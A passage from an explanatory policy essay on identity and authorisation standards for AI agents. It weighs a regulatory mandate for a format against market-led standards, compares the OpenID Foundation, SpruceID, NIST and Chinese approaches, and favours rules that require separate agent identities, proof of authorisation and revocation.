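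A mandate could also strengthen the largest identity providers. The coalition recommends extending organisations' existing login and access systems, which makes adoption easier but also favours the companies that sell those systems. The OpenID Foundation's group expects large organisations to set their own trust policies and smaller ones to get trust decisions as a service. If only a few companies could afford to certify their systems, a small hospital might have to accept their prices and let them see whom its agents dealt with.

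Leaving the matter to the market doesn't remove this danger, since a dominant platform can impose its own format without any law. An open standard would at least let others build compatible products. SpruceID, a company that makes digital identity software, wants permissions to be recorded in portable signed documents that different systems can check independently. That would make it easier for the hospital to change providers, as long as the law didn't restrict who could issue the documents.

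Standards also differ between countries. China's Opinions promote national standards for agent interoperability, on top of guidance such as GB/Z 185-2026, while NIST's project builds largely on OAuth and related standards. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could divide the internet's agents into separate groups. A supplier selling in both markets would then have to translate between the two systems, and could accidentally widen a permission in doing so.

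At present, the case for requiring results is stronger than the case for mandating a format. A law could require organisations to give each agent an identity separate from its user's, keep proof of who authorised any consequential action, and stop the agent when that authority ends. The hospital could meet these requirements with existing tokens and a well-kept log. Regulators could add a common format for particular sectors once independent systems had exchanged authorisation chains correctly and someone other than the designers had tested them against attack.
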